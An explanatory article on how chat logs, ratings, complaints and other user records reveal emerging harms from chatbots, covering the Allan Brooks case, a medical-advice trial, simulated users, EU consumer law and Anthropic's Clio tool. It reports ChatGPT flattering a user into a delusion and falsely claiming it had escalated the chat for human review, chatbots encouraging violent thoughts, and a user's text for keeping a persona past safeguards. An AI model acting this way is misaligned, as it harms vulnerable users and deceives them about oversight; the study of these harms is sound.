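# Observed user behaviour as evidence of emerging harms from AI systems

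## What users leave behind and how it can point to harm

People who use AI systems leave records such as messages, ratings, login times, complaints and sometimes lawsuits. Companies, researchers and public authorities read these records to find emerging harms, harms that appear, or that people recognise, only after a system is in use. Drug regulators similarly keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a medicine. Much of the recent work concerns chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which use large language models to generate conversational text. A developer can test a chatbot's answers before release, but can hardly reproduce weeks of private conversation with one person.

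In the spring of 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, he and ChatGPT exchanged more than a million words over 300 hours in about three weeks, and ChatGPT kept endorsing his belief. Another chatbot, Gemini, helped him stop believing it. He has since sued OpenAI, as Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine*.

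The fullest evidence in the case is the chat log, the stored record of messages between a user and an AI system. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read all of it and ran part of it through classifiers, which are programs, often language models, that label conversations or messages by category. Futurism reported that more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages he checked showed unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

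Even a complete log can contain false statements. After Brooks grew suspicious, ChatGPT generated messages claiming that it had marked the conversation for human review as a high-severity incident. It had not, and it had no means to do so. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. A log also doesn't show what a user believes after the conversation ends, and a novelist writing about a deluded mathematician might type many of the same sentences as Brooks.

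An analyst would have learned less from the other records. Login times would have shown Brooks at the keyboard for about fourteen hours a day, but a programmer working to a deadline might keep the same hours. If he pressed the thumbs-up button under replies that praised his formula, OpenAI's figures counted him as a satisfied customer and improved as his belief grew firmer. The exchange that helped him out was with Gemini, another company's product, so OpenAI's records would not have included it. Only his messages to OpenAI's support staff explicitly described the psychological harm.

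### The kinds of record

A behavioural signal is something observable in how people use an AI system, such as a phrase, a rating or a pattern of visits, that may indicate harm. Signals come from six kinds of record.

| Kind of record | Who holds it | Harm it can show | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message content | The company; users, who can save their own logs | Replies that reinforce a false belief, talk of suicide or violence, dangerous advice | What the user thinks and does away from the screen |
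| Timing, length and frequency of use | The company; in part, market-research firms | Dependence, lost sleep, sudden escalation | Heavy use for work or pleasure looks the same |
| Ratings and regenerated answers | The company | Faults that users notice and dislike | Harm that the user enjoys or does not notice |
| Patterns across one account or many | The company | Slow change in one person; one fault that affects many people | Use under other accounts or on rival products |
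| Reactions to a model update or withdrawal | The company; public forums | Attachment to a particular model; harm that a new version brings | People who leave without a word |
| Traces outside the product: posts, complaints, clinical notes, court filings | Online platforms, regulators, clinics, courts | Consequences in a person's life, such as illness or death | Few people report, often late and without the log |

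Message content has the most detail but takes the most work to read. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. There were too many to label by hand, so the team had a language model check them for 28 features. It found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) classifies messages for a different purpose, as asking, doing or expressing (voicing views or feelings without seeking information or action). These categories don't distinguish a man who asks whether his formula will save the world from one who asks about a tax form, because both are asking.

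It is hard to know what timing and frequency of use are normal. People send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so growth alone is a weak signal of harm. The figure also excludes users under 18 and users OpenAI has banned, two groups in which a search for harm might well begin. A change in what someone uses the chatbot for may be a stronger signal. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues examined news accounts of 17 cases of psychosis linked to chatbots, and in some of them practical, harmless use gave way to a consuming fixation, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported.

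Quick feedback from users misled OpenAI in April 2025. On the 25th, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI withdrew it four days later and explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts. A regenerated answer, where the user asks the chatbot to try again, is even harder to interpret, because the user may have spotted an error or may be trying to get the reply they wanted in the first place.

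Updates are useful to analysts because the model changes suddenly while its users stay the same. If strange conversations become more common that week, the update is the obvious explanation. When a model is withdrawn, users' grief or anger may point to an attachment that looked like ordinary use while the model was available.

Some behaviour is visible only to someone who connects several conversations. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues got the chatbot to write a ritual text that would preserve its persona despite safeguards, then pasted the text into one conversation after another. Connecting a person's use of several companies' products is much harder, so a user who seems to be cutting down may be talking to another chatbot instead. When Americans who used ChatGPT also installed Claude in early 2026, their time on ChatGPT fell by 5% over the next month, according to data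 in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*.

Few traces appear outside the product, but those that do describe the consequences of using it. In March 2025 a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents, and that he had had a "delusional breakdown". The agency received seven complaints about chatbots and delusions or paranoia, including hers, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Clinicians also see cases that never reach a regulator. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Court filings can be more detailed than complaints or case notes, but they give one party's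 account, which the other party has an incentive to dispute.

### Harm, risk and incident

Harm is damage that someone actually suffers, such as injury, death or financial loss. It also includes what the *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), calls "emotional and relational harms", meaning bad outcomes for people's psychological states, emotional conditions and social lives. Risk is the chance of harm. A patient whose chatbot advises him to stop his medication is at risk, and if he stops and falls ill, he has come to harm. A risk factor is an observable behaviour that makes harm more likely without proving that it happened. Most behavioural signals are evidence of risk at best.

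An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. An incident report is a notice of harm involving an AI system, sent to a company, a database or an authority. Many harms are not incidents. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends over a year, for example, has no single event to report. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) argue in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* that the risks of long, relationship-like use build up gradually, and assessors who examine a system before release or at fixed intervals are badly placed to catch them.

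It also matters whether the harm falls on the user or on other people. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". The first replies appeared to encourage him, Nolan writes, before safety filters took effect and later replies urged him to seek help. He reportedly charged at police officers with a knife the same day, and they shot him dead. Taylor died, but he had also threatened others. Similar exchanges appear in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, where chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of the cases in which users disclosed them.

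Harm to users leaves different evidence from harm to other people. A harmed user or their family can complain, sue, or give the chat log to researchers, which is called data donation. A stranger whom the user attacks or defrauds may never learn that a chatbot was involved and has no log to share.

### The scale of use

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that it passed one billion in August and that OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion by late September. About 250 million people a week use its voice features, which include dictation and spoken conversation. Other chatbots have far fewer users. PYMNTS reports that Claude, for example, had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026.

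About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter do so almost daily, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by JCOTS. In 2025, 64% of American teenagers used them and 28% did so almost daily. Fewer people use chatbots for emotional support, and estimates vary. Pew found that 14% of American adults use them for companionship or emotional support. In a British study by the government's AI Security Institute, around a third of respondents had used them for emotional support within the past year.

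### From a record to a decision

For user behaviour to inform a decision, someone has to keep a trace of it, recognise a signal of harm in that trace, estimate how common the problem is, judge its cause and then act. Any of these five steps can fail even when the others succeed.

A record of user behaviour may be unavailable because it never existed, the user deleted it, or nobody can process it. Moore and colleagues left out logs in languages other than English and logs in awkward formats such as image files, so their results don't cover those conversations.

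Someone has to pick out the relevant messages, and the finding then has to reach a person who can use it. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Classifiers also miss real cases and flag harmless ones, and these errors matter a lot when the harm is rare.

**Prevalence** is the share of users, conversations or messages in which something occurs, and the figure depends on which of the three is counted. Brooks would count as one user and perhaps one conversation, but as an enormous number of messages. The figure depends just as much on who is studied. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the user messages they examined, but all of those messages came from people selected because of their delusions, so the figure can't be used to estimate prevalence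 in the general public. At ChatGPT's present size, even a tiny share is many people. If one in ten thousand weekly users were in Brooks's position, that would be 120,000 people.

A signal that accompanies harm may be a cause of the harm, an effect of it, or the result of something that causes both. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and messages in which a chatbot describes itself as sentient occur much more often in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or long conversations may make such messages more likely. JCOTS finds little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional and relational harms in the general population, although it considers the correlation well enough supported to justify legislation.

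**Action.** Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing his own psychological harm and attaching excerpts. Nolan reports that the replies were largely generic, with advice on personalisation settings, and that nobody escalated the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. Brooks had supplied both the trace and the signal himself. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after four days, which is hardly long enough to establish how many users it had harmed, but few would say that the company should have waited for an estimate.

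### The main views

People who agree that use leaves evidence of harm still disagree about whose evidence to trust. Much policy is based on the assumption that users are informed, weigh the risks and stop when a product does damage. Pi and colleagues criticise this "rational ideal citizen" and want regulators to study what people really do. AI companies analyse their own logs in aggregate and see more conversations than anyone else, but Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that they are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. Moore and colleagues start instead with people who report harm, which gives them detail but doesn't show how typical those people are. JCOTS considers voluntary commitments inadequate and wants the law to mandate transparency, which raises the question of who can compel disclosure, and of what. Defenders of privacy object to the search itself,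 because a person or program has to read private conversations to find distress in them. These groups also disagree about whether chatbots cause the harm or troubled people use them more, whether high ratings and frequent visits are a sign of benefit, whether a signal keeps its meaning as users and models change, and how much error a company or authority may tolerate before it acts on a warning.

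## Planning around an informed user, and what real users do instead

Anyone who regulates or tests chatbots has to assume something about their users. Much law and safety testing assumes that the user is an adult who can understand a warning, ask a clear question and judge the answer. Pi and colleagues think this assumption misleads regulators, but it has lasted for good reasons.

### The case for assuming competence

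A rule that presumes competence treats adults as able to run their own lives. Someone who likes talking to a companion app every evening doesn't have to convince an official that the habit is good for them. Firms can also tell whether they are complying. If the law requires a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine, a firm can display the notice on the day of release and prove that it did so, without anyone reading private conversations. A firm required to prevent emotional dependence would have to watch its users for signs of it, and would learn whether it had complied only after some of them had become dependent.

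Disclosure duties are the clearest example of this approach. The EU's AI Act has transparency provisions meant to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. Some policies also require chatbots to remind users of this regularly, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The regulator makes sure that users have this information and leaves them to decide how to act on it.

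Safety testers also assume a competent user, though less openly. In most safety evaluations, testers send a model single prompts and score each reply, as Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. The method is cheap and repeatable, and it puts nobody at risk. But when the prompt is a medical question, the score predicts what will happen to a patient only if the patient describes the symptoms as fully as the tester did and then follows the advice. To test longer conversations, developers often use a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play the customer or patient.

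These practices assume that users are rational, meaning that they take in information, weigh it and act in their own interest. They also assume that users stay the same, so that a reply which is safe for someone on the first day is still safe three months later. Either assumption can be false while the other is true. A patient may leave out a vital symptom in their only conversation with a chatbot, and a careful user may come to depend on a chatbot's approval only after weeks of sensible questions.

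### The average consumer

The competent user in EU consumer law is the "average consumer". Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, write that the EU's Court of Justice has preferred informing consumers to banning commercial practices since the 1979 case *Cassis de Dijon*. A 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and distorts, or is likely to distort, this person's economic behaviour to a material degree. National judges decide how a typical consumer would react by using their own judgment rather than a statistical test.

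In a case about loans, the Court considered how rational this person is. Between 2015 and 2018 the Italian lender Compass Banca offered its borrowers insurance against events unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but customers signed both contracts at the same time, and Italy's competition authority found that many thought they couldn't have one without the other. The authority asked the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, but offered to contact customers after a week and ask whether they still wanted the policy. The authority fined it €4.7 million. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of classical economics, given the evidence for bounded rationality. That theory holds that people have a limited capacity to absorb information and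 often decide without it.

Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advised the Court, replied that EU law had never required consumers to be perfectly rational. In his view, "reasonably" doesn't mean "perfectly", and a consumer who buys compulsively or under emotional stress may be unable to make an informed decision. He explains in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024) that the standard came from cases in which judges weighed the risk of misleading consumers against free trade, and that it leaves only very credulous or careless people unprotected.

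In November 2024 the Court agreed that judges may take cognitive biases into account, but held that the risk of a bias is not enough. Someone has to establish that the practice, in its particular circumstances, would materially distort a reasonable consumer's behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, sees more room for change in how courts picture the consumer. According to the legal commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), more data about behaviour could never settle the matter, because judges are really deciding how much protection consumers ought to have.

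The ruling answers the crudest criticism of the standard, since the law's competent user can be tired, hurried or confused. But it also weakens one argument for the standard, because the Court held that the directive rules out a general, preventive duty to give customers a cooling-off period. An authority may order a particular trader to provide one only after establishing that the trader's practice is unfair, by which time customers have already signed, and only if no less restrictive measure would work as well. The test also suits decisions made at a particular moment, such as taking out a policy, better than beliefs that form over three weeks of conversation.

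### A trial with 1,298 people

The best evidence on whether people can use a chatbot's knowledge comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each up to two of ten short descriptions of a patient at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others separately listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

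The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the human participants with simulated patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Under half, but with 1.76 times the odds of people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |
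| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were worse at identifying conditions than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. Across all the groups, 43% of answers gave the right level of care, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out information needed for a correct answer. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario, and participants often did not include the correct suggestion in their final answer. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third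 of the suggestions were correct.

Even a perfectly logical person with no medical training doesn't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions, so it would be unfair to blame all of this on irrational users. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. One participant did act much as people who defend users' competence would hope, holding back a piece of information and later using it to check the model's suggestions.

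The trial is limited because its participants imagined an illness, without the fear or urgency of having one, its scenarios covered common conditions, and its three models date from 2024. Current models are far stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether their users would do better too. At least for the older models, benchmark scores poorly predicted how well users did. The team tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

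### Simulated users

The simulated patients did better than the real ones, but the bigger problem was that their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. If they had been a good guide, real people would have scored about ten points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored ten points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, depending on the model, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions, where the simulation had no predictive value. The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

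More recent models still make unconvincing users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The best simulator scored 76 on a 100-point index of resemblance to human behaviour and feedback, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely expressed uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting as a person would. They also rated the service more generously than people did. Models with greater general ability weren't reliably better at imitating people.

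Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make an agent look more successful than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), however, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulation made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too bad on the hardest. A tester therefore can't correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, whose problems a company might already tend to overlook.

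Simulators may improve. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones on coding and writing tasks, and describes an early attempt to narrow it by combining simulators with complementary strengths. But checking whether a simulator has improved requires records of real people to compare it with, so simulation can reduce the need to observe users but not eliminate it.

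### Warnings and the privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is that people express strong concern about their personal data and then give it away. Pi and colleagues cite convenience, trust in platforms and a tendency to underestimate long-term risks as explanations. They add that terms of service are long and dense, so people agree without understanding them. A law that counts this agreement as informed consent relies on users reading the terms.

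The paradox is also a problem for anyone who would rather study behaviour, because a record of what someone did can fit several explanations. The principle of revealed preference holds that people's choices show what is good for them by their own standards, so it treats carelessness about privacy as proof that people don't value it much. But they may be badly informed, have no acceptable alternative, or care about privacy in general while seeing little harm in one particular app.

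Telling users that a chatbot is not human raises a different problem, because they may understand this and form an attachment anyway. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that this is why the EU's transparency provisions don't prevent slow psychological harm. He recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled by how deeply people became involved with a simple program. Krook also cites evidence that labels can increase users' trust in a system.

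The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further, warning that repeated reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. Users might also confide more in something they know is a machine, according to the radio station WUWM, although the law doesn't protect those confidences as it would a conversation with a doctor. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they call for research into how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). The case against disclosure is therefore much weaker than Bean and colleagues' findings about medical advice. A single notice is easy to provide and may help someone who is mistaken about what they are talking to, but it is a poor reason to assume that other users are safe.

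### Users who change

A researcher can test in an afternoon whether people understand a chatbot's advice, but finding out whether months of use change them takes much longer. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term "interaction harms" for problems that develop through repeated use, such as unhealthy attachment, manipulation and overreliance. Single-prompt tests can miss these harms when each reply is harmless and the damage comes from repetition, as it might if a chatbot praised every one of a user's ideas for a month. They can also miss worrying behaviour that appears only later in a conversation. In a 2025 study, Ibrahim and other researchers found that chatbots' expressions of selfhood, emotion and relationship arise disproportionately after the opening reply.

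A test that examines only the model's words also can't show whether a reply changed anyone's mind, even if a classifier labels the reply as manipulative. The effect may depend on who is asking. Testers usually write prompts for one generic user, but real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models respond to some of these differences.

Ibrahim and colleagues want testers to begin with what people are trying to do and how they work with the system. Testers should then measure how the system affects them, using questionnaires about their beliefs and feelings as well as observations such as whether they follow its advice. Chat logs, controlled experiments and simulations can all contribute. Logs record natural behaviour and contain rare events, but companies seldom share them and they are weak evidence of cause. Experiments are better at isolating causes but are expensive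 and artificial. Simulations spare vulnerable people from exposure to a suspected harm, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest them for studying young people and mental health. Relying on them there is risky, because a simulator that can't convincingly play an annoyed airline passenger is unlikely to be much better at playing a teenager in distress. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, so it doesn't estimate how common interaction harms are.

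Pi and colleagues want regulators to rely on "interaction-centric knowledge" instead of presumptions about users. They mean evidence from real use about how people and AI systems change each other over time, including users' attitudes and actions, the system's adaptations to them, and the consequences for individuals and society. The system's adaptations matter because many chatbots remember earlier conversations. If someone's messages become more personal over several months, the user may have grown to trust the chatbot, or the chatbot may have kept returning to personal subjects. An analyst needs both sides of the conversation to tell which.

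Pi and colleagues object mainly that existing studies are too short, citing a World Bank trial in which generative AI improved learning after six weeks. The trial doesn't show how the students would fare over several years, or whether AI affected anything besides their test results. Surveys record how people feel on one day. In AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (2026), Pi adds that people can report only what they remember or consciously notice, so surveys may miss a gradual loss of independence. Laboratories are artificial, and people treat the same system differently depending on whether a researcher introduces it as caring or manipulative. Companies also update their models so often that a second team may be unable to repeat a study. The longer studies that Pi and colleagues want would be affected even more by drift, a change over time in users,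 models or definitions that alters what a measurement means.

Pi and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence. Logs would record what people do with a system over months or years, while diaries, interviews and direct observation would help explain why. A log might show that a man began sending fifty messages a night in March, and his diary might show that he lost his job that week. Researchers would then add each new finding to a "living evidence review", a continuously updated summary, so that policymakers needn't wait years for a final report. Pi and colleagues admit that observing people in daily life is slow and depends heavily on the observer's interpretation. Keeping a diary of every conversation with a chatbot may also change how people use it.

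The criticism of short studies is too sweeping. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which each participant completed at most two scenarios, and it exposed a serious failure that exam questions and simulations had missed. Pi and colleagues themselves praise Britain's Competition and Markets Authority for using behavioural experiments to study how default settings influence people's choices. Short experiments are often enough to test whether users are rational, but they are badly suited to finding out whether users change over time.

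The evidence behind the proposal is also thin. It comes from a workshop in Britain with 13 specialists: five university researchers, four people from regulators and four from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. They rarely disagreed, though they debated whether AI could strengthen critical thinking as well as weaken it. Pi and colleagues suggest they agreed so often because the discussion was about general challenges rather than specific predictions, and because most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory rather than building AI products. A product designer might have asked who would pay for a study lasting several years, or what a company should do in the meantime. The workshop shows what one group of experts considered important, but it included no observations of users, so it can't show that the harms they feared are happening.

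Pi and colleagues favour regulation that would judge companies by outcomes such as users' autonomy and psychological well-being. Their model is the Consumer Duty of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which focuses on results for customers and leaves firms some freedom over how to achieve them. This approach also has a drawback for firms, which can check whether they have displayed a notice much more easily than whether they have preserved someone's autonomy. Pi and colleagues recommend defining clear measures of these outcomes, but until regulators agree on them, the defender's point about predictability still holds.

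### Too late for the first people harmed

Someone who defends planning around a competent user can also reply that by the time a pattern of harm appears in logs or complaints, people have already experienced it, and a rule based on their records comes too late to help them. A disclosure duty or a safety test would at least have been in place when they opened their accounts.

This objection is strong against relying on complaints and court records, but much weaker against observation in general, because researchers can also observe people before a product is released. None of the participants in Bean and colleagues' study had the illness in their scenario, so a wrong answer did them no harm. Paying them £2.25 each came to about £3,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of developing a model. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public deployment in healthcare.

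Harms that take months to develop are harder to detect before release. A company is unlikely to run a year-long trial before each release, and it would be wrong to deliberately expose vulnerable people to something that might make them ill. Some harms will therefore be discovered only after people start using the system. But a rule designed for competent users wouldn't necessarily have protected the first victims either. Allan Brooks's false belief was about a mathematical formula, so a notice that he was talking to a machine would not have corrected it.

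A regulator could protect the first users from a slow harm only by acting before there was good evidence of it, for example by limiting how long one person can talk to a chatbot each day. That may sometimes be sensible, but it assumes that some adults won't stop when they should, which the defender wanted to avoid assuming. The objection about timing therefore supports precaution as much as it supports trusting users to look after themselves.

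Observation can do more to protect later users. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once experiments have linked a model behaviour to an effect on people, testers can check other models for that behaviour with quick, cheap prompts before release. The test's assumptions about users then come from evidence, though it will still miss a new model that harms people in some other way.

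## Reading company chat logs in aggregate

Researchers at AI companies argue that chat logs can reveal harms nobody thought to test for, at a scale no survey reaches. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reason that testers can check only for problems somebody has imagined, so a large sample of what people actually did can reveal others. A kind of conversation that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about 150 times in a sample of 1.5 million. A survey that asked a thousand people about their latest conversation would probably miss it.

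Staff can't read millions of messages a day, many of them private and some distressing, so company researchers use language models to read them. Analysts mostly see summaries and counts.

### Two public collections

Researchers outside these companies had already collected logs by offering free chatbots to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations that visitors to the researchers' website held with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million more, collected by May 2024 using the models behind ChatGPT. Its users had to accept and then confirm a separate agreement on data collection before they could use the chatbot. Neither site asked people to create an account.

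People who accept such an offer aren't typical users. Many visitors to the LMSYS site came to test models against each other. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in these sessions. Zheng and colleagues also found batches of near-identical messages that scripts had probably submitted. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both collections, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

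Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over WildChat, and 10.46% of user messages were flagged by at least one, mostly for sexual content. But WildChat's messages came from a free service that required no account, which may well attract people who want to write such messages anonymously, so the figure is a poor guide to how ordinary ChatGPT users behave.

Slow harms are even harder to find in these collections. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later, larger version of WildChat, which identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address. After cleaning, it contained 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 each. Some people will have used several addresses, but an analyst can't reliably link their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M has even less information about its users, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points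 out.

Outsiders still rely on the collections because they have little other data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looks for failures in WildChat transcripts from 2023 and 2024, although ChatGPT has long since switched to other models. The paper also excludes conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, which might contain some of the harm.

### How Clio works

Clio, a tool Anthropic announced in December 2024, groups similar conversations with its chatbot Claude without anyone having to read them. Suppose Nadia tells Claude that her sister Marta, a nurse in Leeds, has forgotten her birthday again, and asks whether Marta is a narcissist. Claude replies that she clearly is. Nadia asks for a text message breaking off contact, Claude writes one, and Nadia answers that it's perfect and she is sending it now.

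Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A simple program can extract some of them, such as the number of exchanges. For others, a language model answers questions such as which language the conversation is in, what the user wanted, and how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For this conversation, it might write that the user wanted to understand a relative's behaviour and draft a message ending contact, without mentioning Marta, Leeds or the nursing job.

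Another model turns that summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that act as coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby coordinates even if they share few words. Nadia's summary would be close to one about uninviting a cousin from a wedding and far from one about a broken spreadsheet.

An algorithm called k-means then sorts the positions into a chosen number of clusters, k. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, reassigns the summaries, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the summaries and their centres. Every summary has to join a cluster, so an unusual conversation goes into the closest one even if it fits poorly.

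Claude next reads a random sample of 50 summaries from Nadia's cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and description that distinguish the cluster from the summaries around it. The title might be "Draft difficult messages to family members".

A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in levels. Claude proposes broader categories for groups of about 40 neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. The number of clusters shrinks by the same ratio at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has 100 in the middle. Nadia's cluster might sit under "Advise on family conflict", which might sit under "Help with relationships and personal life".

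Clio has four privacy checks. The model that summarises each conversation and the model that describes each cluster must both omit private details. Clio then discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

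The whole process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

An analyst who opened Nadia's cluster would learn that people ask Claude to write awkward messages to their families, but not that Claude had diagnosed a woman it knew only from her sister's complaints, because the model summarising the chat had been asked what the user wanted. With the same question, the summary of Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT might have been a request for help with a mathematical theory. Analysts who use Clio don't have to name a harm in advance, but to find it they have to choose a question whose answer would include it.

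### What Clio found

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, which the team thinks was partly because Claude was evasive with such material. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left some topics out.

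The test shows that Clio can recover topics that Claude was asked to write about. It doesn't measure how often Clio finds harms that nobody has defined, which is much harder to score because the testers would already need to know about those harms.

Clio's clearest successes came from comparing accounts. In late September 2024, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), the tool revealed a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also exposed accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed several of these schemes because the wording varied.

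Some of the privacy protections behind Anthropic's published statistics don't apply to its safety investigations. For these, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, which is necessary to ban anyone.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing classifiers for harmful conversations. They compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations in each cluster with the cluster's average concern score, and found a correlation of 0.71. They then examined clusters where the two measures differed. The classifiers had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and job seekers' CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and had flagged only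 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

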